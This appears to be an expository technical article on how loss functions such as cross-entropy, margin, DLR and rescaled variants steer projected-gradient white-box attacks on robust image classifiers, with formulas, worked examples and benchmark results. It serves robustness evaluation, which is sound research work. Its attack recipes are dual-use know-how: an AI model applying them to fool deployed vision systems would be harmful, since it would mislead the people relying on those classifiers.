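# Combining losses in targeted white-box attacks on image classifiers

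## How white-box attacks test an image classifier

An adversarial attack on an image classifier searches for a small change to a picture that makes the classifier give a wrong label. Researchers use such attacks mainly to test classifiers that their makers believe to be robust. They attack every image in a test set and report the share that the classifier still labels correctly. If the attack is weak, this share is too high and the classifier looks safer than it is. Most attacks follow the gradient of a loss function, a formula that scores how close the classifier is to a mistake. Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, conclude from earlier experiments that no single loss works best for every classifier, so strong attacks combine several.

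### The classifier and the changes an attacker may make

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, including 10,000 for testing. Each pixel has three colour values, so an image $x$ consists of 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually rescale from 0–255 to 0–1. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes. ImageNet has much larger photographs, and researchers normally use its 1,000-class version.

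The classifier computes one score for each class $i$, the logit $z_i(x)$, and answers with the class whose logit is largest:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_i z_i(x).$$

The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. It preserves their order, so the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. Below, $y$ is the true class of the image and $K$ is the number of classes.

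A threat model defines which changes count as small. The most common one is the $\ell_\infty$ ball, which limits the change to each number separately. The attacker may choose any $x'$ with $|x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$ for every $i$. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is $\varepsilon = 8/255$, or eight steps on the 0–255 scale. A colour value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128, and the attacker may change all 3,072 values in the image at once. Values must also stay between 0 and 255, so a value of 3 can fall only to 0.

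The $\ell_2$ ball instead limits the overall length of the change, $\sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2} \le \varepsilon$, usually with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ on CIFAR-10. Within this limit, an attacker can move every value by about 2.3 steps, or move a single value by 127 steps if all the others stay fixed. A change of eight steps in every value has an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, far outside this ball.

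Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) use these two budgets for both CIFAR data sets in *RobustBench*, a public benchmark of robust classifiers, and a tighter $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255 for ImageNet. Earlier papers chose these limits so that the true label should stay the same anywhere in the ball. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that resisting such changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness, since an image can also change in colour, rotation and many other ways.

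In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the classifier's architecture and weights, and can therefore compute how any function of the logits changes with each pixel. A black-box attacker can only submit images and read the output. Antoniou and colleagues point out that real attackers more often have only black-box access. Evaluators still prefer white-box attacks because they are much stronger.

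### Why the attacker needs a surrogate loss

The attacker wants an image $x'$ in the allowed set $S$ that maximises the 0-1 loss, a function with the value 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right:

$$\max_{x' \in S} \; L_{0/1}(x', y), \qquad L_{0/1}(x', y) = \mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max_i z_i(x') \ne y\big].$$

Suppose the true class has a logit of 6.0 and the runner-up 4.5. A slight change to the image brings them to 5.99 and 4.52. The attacker has made some progress, but the 0-1 loss stays at 0. Its gradient is zero everywhere except on the boundary between right and wrong labels, where the loss jumps and has no gradient. A gradient method that starts from a correctly classified image therefore gets a vector of zeros and never moves.

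Attackers maximise a surrogate loss, a differentiable function of the logits that tends to rise as the classifier gets closer to an error. The most common choice is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the true class.

An attack that replaces the 0-1 loss with a surrogate can miss a misclassified image, because the image with the highest surrogate loss may be correctly classified. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, construct an example that is easy to check with ten classes. At one point in the allowed set, the true class has probability 0.11, one other class has 0.09 and the remaining eight have 0.10 each, so the classifier is still right, with a cross-entropy of 2.21. At another point, the true class has 0.49 and a single rival has 0.51. The classifier is now wrong, but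 the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy perfectly will choose the first point and report that the attack failed.

Robey and colleagues also prove that the discontinuous problem has a faithful replacement, which is to maximize the difference $z_t(x') - z_y(x')$ between the logit of a wrong class $t$ and that of the true class $y$, over all wrong classes and all allowed images. If the maximum is positive, the image that reaches it is an adversarial example, and if it is negative, none exists. This gives $K-1$ problems with usable gradients, one for each wrong class, or nine on CIFAR-10. The proof assumes that the attacker finds the true maximum, but gradient steps on a deep network don't guarantee this. In practice the search can get stuck short of the maximum even when the loss has the right one, so attackers have to compare losses by experiment.

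### Projected gradient descent

Saito and Roy (2018), in *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness*, credit the first targeted white-box attack on convolutional networks to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change $r$, in $\ell_2$ length, that would make the network give an image a chosen label. Since the exact problem is hard, they used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, to minimise a weighted sum of the size of $r$ and the loss for the chosen label, and searched for the smallest weight on size that still produced the label. In one set of pictures, the network AlexNet labelled every altered image "ostrich". Later attacks mostly fixed the size of the change in advance. The fast gradient sign method took a single step of size $\varepsilon$, and multi-step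 versions followed. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent (PGD) with random starts the standard tool.

One step of PGD for the $\ell_\infty$ ball is

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_S\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y)\big)\Big),$$

where $L$ is the surrogate loss, $\alpha$ the step size and $\Pi_S$ the return to the allowed set. (The attacker climbs the loss, so "ascent" would be the better word, but the name has stuck.) The whole procedure, close to the general version in Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, runs as follows:

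1. **Start.** Pick a random point in the allowed set around the original image. Some versions start from the original image itself.
2. **Gradient.** Compute how the surrogate loss changes with each of the image's numbers. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.
3. **Sign step.** Keep only the sign of each entry of the gradient, and move every number up or down by the same amount $\alpha$. For the $\ell_2$ ball, divide the gradient by its length instead.
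4. **Projection.** Reset any number that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value to the nearest permitted value, and keep everything between 0 and 1. For the $\ell_2$ ball, shrink the whole change to length $\varepsilon$ if it is longer.
5. **Check.** Look at the label of the new image. If it is wrong, stop: the attack has succeeded.
6. **Repeat and restart.** Otherwise go back to the gradient. When the steps run out, begin again from a new random point, up to a fixed number of restarts.

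Suppose a colour value is 120, $\varepsilon$ is eight steps and $\alpha$ is two. If the random start puts the value at 125 and its gradient is positive, the first update moves it to 127 and the second to 129, which the projection cuts back to 128. It stays there until the sign of its gradient changes.

The attack uses the surrogate loss only to compute gradients. The check for success uses the 0-1 loss, so a poor surrogate can make the search miss an adversarial example but can never produce a false success. An attacker can therefore change the surrogate without changing what counts as a success, and the pseudocode of Gowal and colleagues allows a different surrogate at each restart.

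Restarts can matter a good deal. Mądry and colleagues attacked a robust classifier of MNIST handwritten digits, with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ on the 0–1 scale. PGD with 40 steps reduced its accuracy to 93.2% after one run and 90.4% after twenty. With 100 steps and twenty runs, accuracy fell to 89.3%. Separately, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and found that the final cross-entropy values were close together. From this, they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima than PGD. But this evidence concerns only cross-entropy values, and in the example with ten classes, the point with the higher cross-entropy was the one classified correctly. An attack using another loss might therefore find a wrong label nearby, even when the cross-entropy values cluster tightly.

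PGD requires several choices, above all the step size. Gowal and colleagues report that the usual recipe, the sign step with cross-entropy and a fixed $\alpha$ of about $\varepsilon/10$, was never the best choice on any model they had tested over a year. Croce and Hein (2020) automated the step size in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Their Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with a very large step of $2\varepsilon$ and adds momentum, so each update combines three quarters of the new projected step with one quarter of the previous move. At set checkpoints, which for a run of 100 iterations fall at 22, 41, 57 and so on, the algorithm halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent updates raised the loss. It also halves the step if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step was not halved there. After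 each halving, it returns to the point with the highest surrogate loss so far. The attacker chooses only the number of iterations. With cross-entropy, APGD beat the best of six fixed-step variants on 32 of 43 models. It lost mainly on defences that distort the gradient, where a fixed step of $2\varepsilon$ worked best.

### The classifiers under attack

An ordinary classifier is hardly a test of an attack. The RobustBench website listed one in 2020 with an accuracy of 94.78% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.00% under attack at 8/255. Comparisons between attacks need classifiers that resist, and most of these come from adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues wrote as a problem in two layers:

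$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is an attack, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the classifier does well even on the attacked images. In practice, the training program runs a few steps of PGD on each batch of images and trains on the results. Their CIFAR-10 classifier, trained with seven steps of PGD, reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under one gradient-sign step, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps of PGD.

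For some years researchers tested new attacks on just two well-known models per data set, and Croce and colleagues warn that some attacks may have become overfitted to those two. RobustBench therefore includes a collection of trained models, more than 80 at the time of the paper, that anyone can download and attack. Their robust accuracy varies widely. *Auto-ART* (2026) uses ten models from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard with robust accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69%. The robust CIFAR-10 models sampled in *VanillaBench* (2026) score between 27% and 64% under attack and between 82% and 94% on clean images. Researchers usually measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that, according to *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), is still widely considered the most reliable evaluation.

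### Any wrong class, or one in particular

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a class $t$ in advance and succeeds only if the classifier outputs $t$. If the goal is to have a cat classified as a truck, for example, having it classified as a frog is a failure. *Towards Robust Deep Learning with Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (2020) treats both as attacks with a set of permitted target labels, which contains one label in the targeted case and every wrong label in the untargeted case. A targeted attack must raise $z_t$ above every other logit, which on CIFAR-10 means satisfying nine inequalities at once. An untargeted attack needs only one inequality, $z_i > z_y$ for at least one wrong class $i$.

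Many robustness tests use a targeted loss for an untargeted attack. The attacker picks a class $t$ and tries to increase $z_t - z_y$, but accepts any wrong label. The attack succeeds as soon as $z_t$ exceeds $z_y$, even if $t$ never becomes the top class, because the classifier predicts the class with the largest logit and that can no longer be $y$. For example, if the true class is cat with a logit of 2.0, the target is dog with 2.3, and frog has 3.1, the classifier predicts frog. The targeted loss of Croce and Hein is therefore designed only to achieve $z_t > z_y$, not to make $t$ the top class.

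Aiming at one wrong class can give an attack a better search direction than accepting any wrong class. Saito and Roy built a CIFAR-10 classifier that assigns each class a random codeword of 128 numbers and picks the class whose codeword is closest to the network's output. Against untargeted PGD with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, its accuracy was 83.9%. Against the same attack with a random target for each image, it gave the target label 46.7% of the time. If the target was never the true class, these were all misclassifications, so accuracy was at most 53.3% and the untargeted figure was about 30 points too high. A likely reason is that the untargeted loss only pushed the output away from the true codeword, and in 128 dimensions there are many ways to do that without coming near another codeword. This network was unusual and the perturbation was large, and the gap is much smaller on ordinary classifiers.

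### Why measured robustness is an upper bound

The true robust accuracy of a classifier is the share of test images that it labels correctly at every point of the allowed set. Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no practical method is likely to do so for large ones. An attack checks only a few hundred or a few thousand points per image. If the classifier mislabels any of them, the image is not robust. If it labels them all correctly, there may be no adversarial example, or the attack may have missed one. Measured robust accuracy counts the image as robust in both cases, so it can only equal or exceed the true value. Certification methods prove a lower bound, which is often far below the true value.

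The classifier of Mądry and colleagues shows how an upper bound moves. Their own twenty-step PGD gave 45.8%. In 2020 the RobustBench leaderboard, which uses stronger attacks, put the model from that paper at 44.04%. (Its clean accuracy there is 87.14%, slightly below the 87.3% in the paper, so the two measurements may not match in every detail.)

An evaluator who runs several attacks on each image and counts a success if any one of them works is taking a union of attacks. Let $E_A$ be the set of images that attack $A$ breaks, $E_B$ the set that attack $B$ breaks, and $N$ the number of test images. Then

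$$R_{A \cup B} = 1 - \frac{|E_A \cup E_B|}{N} \;\le\; \min(R_A, R_B).$$

Suppose $A$ breaks 500 of 1,000 images and $B$ breaks 480, including 460 that $A$ also breaks. Alone, they give robust accuracies of 50% and 52%. Together they break 520 images and give 48%, so adding the weaker attack improves the estimate. If $B$ had broken only images that $A$ also breaks, the figure would have stayed at 50%. Adding an attack can never raise the figure, and since the true robust accuracy is no higher than any of these figures, a lower one is at least as close to it. The evaluator can save time by running $B$ only on the images that $A$ failed to break, as RobustBench does.

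This guarantee holds only if the classifier gives the same answer each time it sees the same image. Otherwise, a lucky run could count as a success. Attack $A$ must also keep its full budget. If the evaluator has a fixed number of gradient steps and shortens $A$ to make room for $B$, the union may break fewer images than $A$ would have broken alone. The guarantee also covers only separate attacks. Adding two losses together, or switching from one to the other halfway through a run, changes the search path and may miss images that either loss alone would have broken.

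## The losses that attacks combine, and how each can fail

Most white-box attacks on image classifiers use one of three untargeted losses: cross-entropy, the margin loss or the difference of logits ratio. The last two also have targeted versions. All of these are short formulas in the logits, and the untargeted ones are different mixtures of the same targeted losses.

### The formulas

Written out in the logits, cross-entropy (CE) is

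$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The margin loss compares the true class with its strongest rival:

$$M = \max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y.$$

The margin loss, $\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$, is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the true class $y$. It is negative while the classifier is right and positive once it is wrong. Many papers call it the CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner, who tried several formulas and got the best results with this one. Its targeted version, the logit difference $z_t - z_y$, uses the logit of a fixed class $t$ instead of the highest wrong logit.

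Croce and Hein introduced the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin loss by the gap between the largest and the third-largest logit:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{M}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}.$$

Here $\pi$ sorts the logits from largest to smallest, so $z_{\pi_3}$ is the third largest. (Antoniou and colleagues misprint the numerator as the sum of the two logits instead of their difference.) DLR doesn't change if a constant is added to every logit, because both gaps stay the same, or if every logit is multiplied by a positive constant, because the constant cancels. When the classifier is right, DLR lies between −1 and 0.

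The targeted version needs a different denominator:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})}.$$

If the true class ranks first and the target ranks third, the old denominator equals $z_y - z_t$, which is the numerator with its sign reversed. The loss is then −1 for any such image, and its gradient is zero. Using the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits in the denominator avoids this.

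The table compares the losses for a classifier with five classes and a picture of a cat. The logits are 4 for cat, 3 for dog, 2 for frog, 1 for deer and 0 for truck, which give probabilities of 0.636, 0.234, 0.086, 0.032 and 0.012. The last column shows the effect of multiplying all the logits by ten, which leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged because the logits stay in the same order.

| Loss | Value | Value with logits × 10 |
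|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.452 | 0.00005 |
| Margin loss | −1 | −10 |
| Logit difference, target frog | −2 | −20 |
| DLR | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Targeted DLR, target frog | −0.8 | −0.8 |

### Untargeted losses as mixtures of targeted ones

Moving $-z_y$ inside the logarithm gives another way to write cross-entropy:

$$\mathrm{CE} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i\neq y} e^{z_i - z_y}\Big).$$

Each exponent is the targeted logit difference for one wrong class. Differentiating with respect to the image gives

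$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x (z_i - z_y),$$

so a cross-entropy step follows a weighted sum of all the targeted gradients, in which each class has its current probability as its weight. For the cat picture, dog supplies 64% of the total weight, frog 24%, deer 9% and truck 3%.

The margin loss is the maximum of the same differences, so its gradient is the targeted gradient for the runner-up, here dog, until another class overtakes it. DLR also promotes the runner-up, but it pushes the image away from the third-ranked class as well, because lowering that class's logit widens the denominator and so increases the loss. For the cat picture, DLR's gradient is half the targeted gradient for dog minus a quarter of the one for frog.

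An untargeted loss still selects a target class at every step, based on the current logits. The wrong class that is closest at that step may not be one that can become the top prediction anywhere in the allowed set.

The two formulas also show how loosely cross-entropy tracks the margin. With $K$ classes,

$$\log(1 + e^{M}) \;\le\; \mathrm{CE} \;\le\; \log\big(1 + (K-1)e^{M}\big).$$

With ten classes and a margin close to zero, cross-entropy can take any value from about 0.69 to about 2.30, depending on how many other classes score close to the true class. Robey and colleagues used this variation in their ten-class example.

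### A one-dimensional example

A small artificial case shows how the choice of loss can decide whether an attack succeeds. The image has a single adjustable number $d$, which the attacker may set anywhere from −1 to 1. There are three classes, with logits

$$z_y = 0, \qquad z_1 = -0.5 + 0.4d, \qquad z_2 = -0.8 - d.$$

The model never predicts class 1, because that class's logit reaches at most −0.1, at $d = 1$. It predicts class 2 when $d$ is below −0.8, so adversarial examples exist only in that range. At $d = -1$, the class 2 logit is 0.2.

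The attack starts at the original image, $d = 0$, and takes small steps. The logits there are 0, −0.5 and −0.8, so class 1 is the runner-up. The margin loss increases with class 1's logit, which rises with $d$, so the attack increases $d$. Class 1 remains the runner-up until $d = 1$, where the margin is −0.1 and the attack has failed. An attack with DLR also increases $d$, because DLR grows both when class 1's logit rises and when class 2's falls, even though class 2 is the only class that could have won.

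Cross-entropy takes both classes into account. At $d = 0$ their probabilities are 0.295 and 0.219, so its gradient is

$$0.295 \times 0.4 + 0.219 \times (-1) = -0.10.$$

Class 2 has the smaller probability but responds much more strongly to $d$, so the sum is negative. The attack therefore decreases $d$. Class 2 gains weight with each step, and the attack ends at $d = -1$ with a wrong label.

The outcome for both losses depends on the starting point. The margin loss finds the adversarial example from any point below $d = -0.21$, where class 2 becomes the runner-up, and cross-entropy finds it from any point below $d = 0.44$. From a random starting point, the margin loss succeeds 39% of the time and cross-entropy 72%.

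A case where cross-entropy fails is just as easy to build. Let the true logit be 0 again, let one rival have the logit $-0.5 - 0.6d$, and let eight others have $-1 + 0.3d$ each. Only the first rival can exceed the true logit, and only near $d = -1$. An attack using the margin loss moves from $d = 0$ toward $d = -1$ and succeeds. With cross-entropy, the other eight classes together outweigh the first rival in the gradient, so the attack moves to $d = 1$ and fails.

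### Vanishing gradients and the scale of the logits

The weights in the cross-entropy gradient are the probabilities of the wrong classes, which shrink exponentially as the logit gap grows. A small gradient does not necessarily harm an $\ell_\infty$ attack, because the sign step discards its size, but the attack fails when the probabilities become too small for the computer to represent.

Yu and Xu calculate where this happens in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the largest and second-largest logit. The computer rounds $e^{-\Delta}$ to zero once $\Delta$ exceeds about 16.6 in half precision (16 bits per number), 103.3 in single precision (32 bits) or 744.4 in double precision (64 bits). Every weight is then zero, and the image doesn't change.

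Rounding can distort the gradient earlier. If the true class's logit exceeds each of nine others by 20, its probability is about $1 - 1.9\times 10^{-8}$, which single precision stores as exactly 1. The true logit's weight in the gradient, $p_y - 1$, then becomes 0, while the other nine weights, about $2\times 10^{-9}$ each, stay nonzero. The computed gradient still raises the wrong logits but no longer lowers the true one.

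This affected evaluations of neural level sets, a CIFAR-10 defence. Yu and Xu found that most of its logit gaps exceed the single-precision threshold. PGD with cross-entropy reduced the classifier's accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.12%, while PGD with the margin loss, which contains no exponentials, reduced it to 40.07%. Croce and Hein had earlier attacked the same defence with cross-entropy. At the original logit scale, almost every entry of the gradient was zero. They divided the logits by 10, 100 or 1,000, which can't change any predicted label, and this alone made the measured robustness much more accurate.

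The scale of the logits can make cross-entropy fail even when the arithmetic is exact. In the three-class example, multiplying every logit by ten puts the rivals at $d = 0$ at −5 and −8. Their weights in the cross-entropy gradient are then proportional to $e^{-5}$ and $e^{-8}$, a ratio of 20 to 1. The class 1 term outweighs the other, so an attack using cross-entropy moves to $d = 1$ and fails, as it does with the margin loss. This happens for any multiplier above about 3, although scaling does not change the predicted label at any $d$.

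Large logits thus make cross-entropy behave like the margin loss. Very small logits make it give all wrong classes nearly equal weight, even those the attack is unlikely to reach. Yu and Xu also tested hypersphere embedding, a defence whose logit gaps are all below 1. Underflow is impossible with gaps this small, yet cross-entropy left 61.43% robust accuracy, while the margin loss left 55.35%. The nearly equal weighting may explain why cross-entropy was the weaker attack.

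The margin loss is less sensitive to the scale of the logits. Multiplying all logits by ten multiplies its gradient by ten but doesn't change the signs, so in exact arithmetic the sign steps follow the same path. Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle still mask its gradient. The DLR loss prevents this because rescaling the logits doesn't change its value.

### Imbalanced gradients

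The margin loss can also fail. Its gradient is the sum of $\nabla z_{\max}$, which raises the largest wrong-class logit $z_{\max}$, and $\nabla(-z_y)$, which lowers the true-class logit $z_y$. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes how, when these terms point in opposite directions and one is much larger, the larger term determines the direction of the sum, even if the smaller one points to an adversarial example.

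They illustrate this with two classes and one input number $x$, which the attacker may move from 0 to anywhere between −2 and 2. Increasing $x$ lowers the true logit quickly at first, while decreasing it raises the wrong logit slowly. The attack follows the steeper slope to $x = 2$, where the predicted label is still correct. An attack that only raised the wrong logit would have moved toward $x = -2$, where the predicted label is wrong.

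To measure the problem on real images, Ma and colleagues define the gradient imbalance ratio. They keep only the input values for which the two terms have opposite signs, and group them by which term is larger in absolute value. Within each group they add up the absolute values of the combined gradient, and they divide the larger sum by the smaller. Suppose that for one input value the terms are 0.2 from $z_{\max}$ and −1.0 from $-z_y$, and for another they are 0.5 and −0.3. The first contributes 0.8 to the group that $-z_y$ dominates and the second contributes 0.2 to the other group, so the ratio is 4.

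They then ran twenty-step PGD with each term alone. On a standard adversarially trained classifier, using one term weakened the attack, as expected. On four defences with high imbalance, raising $z_{\max}$ alone worked better than the full margin loss. Cross-entropy performed about as well on these models as lowering $z_y$ alone, which suggests that the $z_y$ term dominates cross-entropy too. For one image, the margin loss stayed flat when they moved the image in the direction that lowers the true logit. It rose sharply in the opposite direction, so the attack could succeed on that image only by raising the true logit.

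One likely cause is label smoothing, a training method that replaces the target "100% cat" with something softer and spreads the remainder evenly over the other classes. Ma and colleagues argue that this flattens the wrong-class logits and leaves them with small gradients. They trained the same architecture with and without it:

| Training | PGD, robust accuracy (%) | Margin decomposition, robust accuracy (%) |
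|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary with label smoothing | 10.86 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial | 45.32 | 44.70 |
| Adversarial with label smoothing | 51.15 | 44.54 |

The margin decomposition attack optimizes one term of the margin in its first steps and the whole margin in the remaining steps. Label smoothing adds almost six points to the adversarially trained model's robustness when measured with PGD, but nothing when measured with margin decomposition, the stronger attack.

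The largest gap in their tests is on a defence called adversarial interpolation, which kept 73.05% accuracy under PGD and 45.07% under margin decomposition. Imbalance can't be the only reason for the 28-point gap, because the attacks also use different step sizes. A better search recovers most of the gap, since a margin-loss attack with more varied starting points lowered accuracy to 50.85% without separating the terms, and APGD with DLR lowered it to 52.87%.

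The imbalance ratio is also a poor guide to how much an evaluation overstates robustness, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. It describes the gradient at the original image, and it can fall within a few steps of an attack. Two classifiers that behave identically can also have different imbalance ratios, because adding the same function of the image to every logit changes $\nabla z_{\max}$ and $\nabla(-z_y)$ individually but leaves every label, probability and margin unchanged. In the three-class example, the true logit is constant, so $-z_y$ has no gradient and there is no imbalance, but the margin loss still fails because it follows the wrong rival.

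### Which loss is strongest depends on the model

Antoniou and colleagues compared the three untargeted losses on 25 robust models from RobustBench. To isolate the effect of the loss, they ran plain PGD for 100 steps of fixed size $\varepsilon/4$, always from the original image and without restarts. Five of the results, in per cent robust accuracy:

| Model | Data set | CE | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
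| Zhang2020Geometry | CIFAR-10 | 66.67 | 60.40 | 60.59 |
| Addepalli2021Towards_RN18 | CIFAR-10 | 56.00 | 51.88 | 51.97 |
| Zhang2019You | CIFAR-10 | 46.28 | 47.44 | 47.97 |
| Engstrom2019Robustness | CIFAR-10 | 52.24 | 52.59 | 53.55 |
| Engstrom2019Robustness | ImageNet | 32.64 | 32.64 | 33.16 |

The margin loss was the strongest of the three on 22 models, cross-entropy on two, and they tied on one. The margin loss is therefore a good choice for an evaluator who must pick one in advance. It is also less risky. Choosing it where cross-entropy was better weakened the attack by at most 1.16 points, on Zhang2019You, while choosing cross-entropy over the margin loss on Zhang2020Geometry weakened it by 6.27.

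DLR was weaker than the margin loss on all 25 models of Antoniou and colleagues, which seems to contradict Croce and Hein, who recommend DLR. They ran APGD on 43 models and found an average robust accuracy of 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. On individual models, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. Their collection included defences that distort or hide the gradient, against which a loss that ignores scale is more useful. The 25 models are mostly well-behaved adversarially trained classifiers, on which DLR may simply be at a disadvantage because it also pushes down the third class. Croce and Hein found hardly any difference between the losses with $\ell_2$ perturbations.

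### Rescaling the logits

If cross-entropy depends on the scale of the logits, an attacker can set the scale. Yu and Xu do this with a loss they call MIFPE, short for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors". It applies cross-entropy to logits divided by their own top gap:

$$L_{\mathrm{MIFPE}} = \mathrm{CE}\!\left(\frac{T\,z}{\Delta},\, y\right), \qquad \Delta = z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_2}.$$

The program recomputes $\Delta$ at each step but treats it as a constant when computing the gradient, so the attack can't raise the loss by changing the divisor. With $T = 1$, which the authors recommend, the division always leaves the runner-up exactly 1 below the top logit. The cat picture already has a gap of 1, so its loss stays at 0.452. If the classifier multiplies its logits by ten, the gap becomes 10, and dividing by it brings the loss back to 0.452.

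Yu and Xu tested MIFPE with PGD, using 100 steps, momentum and a shrinking step size. It was the strongest of the four losses on every model in their comparison. On neural level sets, it reduced accuracy to 40.06%, practically the same as the margin loss. On hypersphere embedding, it reduced accuracy to 53.85%, 7.58 points lower than cross-entropy and 1.50 points lower than the margin loss. On the model that RobustBench lists as Zhang2019You, where cross-entropy had beaten the margin loss, MIFPE reduced accuracy to 45.19%, compared with 46.05% for cross-entropy and 47.02% for the margin loss in the same set-up.

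Their explanation is that rounding errors spoil the cross-entropy gradient even when nothing underflows, and that these errors are smallest near $T = 1$. They varied $T$ in an attack on one CIFAR-10 model and found that the attack was strongest near that value. But they repeated the test in half, single and double precision. Rounding errors are about 500 million times smaller in double precision than in single, so if they were the cause, the attack should have improved noticeably. Ordinary PGD hardly changed, and the attack depended on $T$ in much the same way, apart from where underflow set in.

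A simpler explanation fits these results better. Even in exact arithmetic, the scale determines how cross-entropy divides its weight among the wrong classes. A large $T$ puts almost all the weight on the runner-up, a $T$ close to zero spreads it evenly, and a value around 1 gives the runner-up more weight but leaves the others some influence. Another experiment by Yu and Xu supports this explanation. They used underflow to switch off all but the top few logits, and the attack grew stronger as they included more. However, they did this by changing the scale, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the number of classes from that of their weights. Floating-point error does explain the results for neural level sets, but the margin loss solves the problem equally well there.

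### The 2025 analysis of the scaling constant

Yu and Xu found $T = 1$ by experiment. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, try to derive the best value. For an image that the classifier still labels correctly, they rewrite the gradient of the rescaled cross-entropy as a sum over neighbouring gaps in the sorted list of logits. The gap that matters to the attacker is the one between the top two, and its gradient has the coefficient

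$$g(t) = \frac{t}{\Delta}\,\big(1 - p_{\pi_1}\big),$$

where $p_{\pi_1}$ is the top probability after rescaling. They assume that the rounding error is at most a fixed amount, $2^{-23}$ in single precision. The relative error is then smallest where $g$ is largest, and they call that point $t^*$. Similar formulas cover images that already have a wrong label, and targeted attacks before and after success. Their loss, T-MIFPE, recomputes $t^*$ for each image at every step.

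Setting the derivative of $g$ to zero gives

$$t^* = \frac{\Delta\,B\,(B-1)}{-S},$$

where $B$ is the sum of $e^{c(z_j - z_{\pi_1})}$ over all classes, with $c = t/\Delta$, and $S$ is the same sum with each term multiplied by $z_j - z_{\pi_1}$. Because $B$ and $S$ themselves depend on $t$, this is an equation to solve numerically and not a closed formula. Yu and colleagues describe the function behind it as linear in $t$, which it is not.

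The analysis mainly confirms that $t = 1$ was a good choice. The solution is about 1.04 for the cat picture and about 1.28 for a classifier with only two classes. The maximum is also very flat. For the cat picture, $g$ is 0.3639 at its peak and 0.3636 at $t = 1$, so changing $t$ can gain little. In the experiments, T-MIFPE improved on MIFPE by at most 0.19 points on any model, and it was slightly worse on the two ImageNet models.

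### The probability margin loss

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, change the margin loss instead of cross-entropy. Their probability margin attack (PMA) measures the margin in probabilities:

$$L_{\mathrm{PM}} = p_{\max} - p_y, \qquad p_{\max} = \max_{i\neq y} p_i.$$

They observe that the ordinary margin loss is the sum of an untargeted and a targeted cross-entropy, since $-\log p_y + \log p_{\max} = z_{\max} - z_y$. The gradient of the probability margin combines the same two parts with changing weights:

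$$\nabla L_{\mathrm{PM}} = p_y\,\nabla(-\log p_y) + p_{\max}\,\nabla(\log p_{\max}).$$

Written in terms of targeted gradients, with $m$ for the runner-up, this becomes

$$\nabla L_{\mathrm{PM}} = p_m\,\nabla(z_m - z_y) + (p_y - p_m)\,\nabla\mathrm{CE}.$$

The first part is the direction of the margin loss. The second is cross-entropy, with a weight that shrinks as the true class's lead over the runner-up shrinks. The attack therefore uses all the wrong classes while that lead is large, and concentrates on the runner-up near the decision boundary. For the cat picture, dog gets 86% of the weight, compared with 64% under cross-entropy and 100% under the margin loss. The probabilities still depend on the scale of the logits, and this gradient also vanishes if $p_y$ rounds to 1 and the others to 0.

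Xie and colleagues tested the loss on 29 highly ranked RobustBench models. With plain PGD, it beat the best of cross-entropy, DLR and the margin loss on every model, by 0.03 to 1.56 points. The advantage was largest on ImageNet, averaging 1.22 points. The full PMA attack adds the two-stage schedule of margin decomposition to this loss, so its results don't measure the loss alone.

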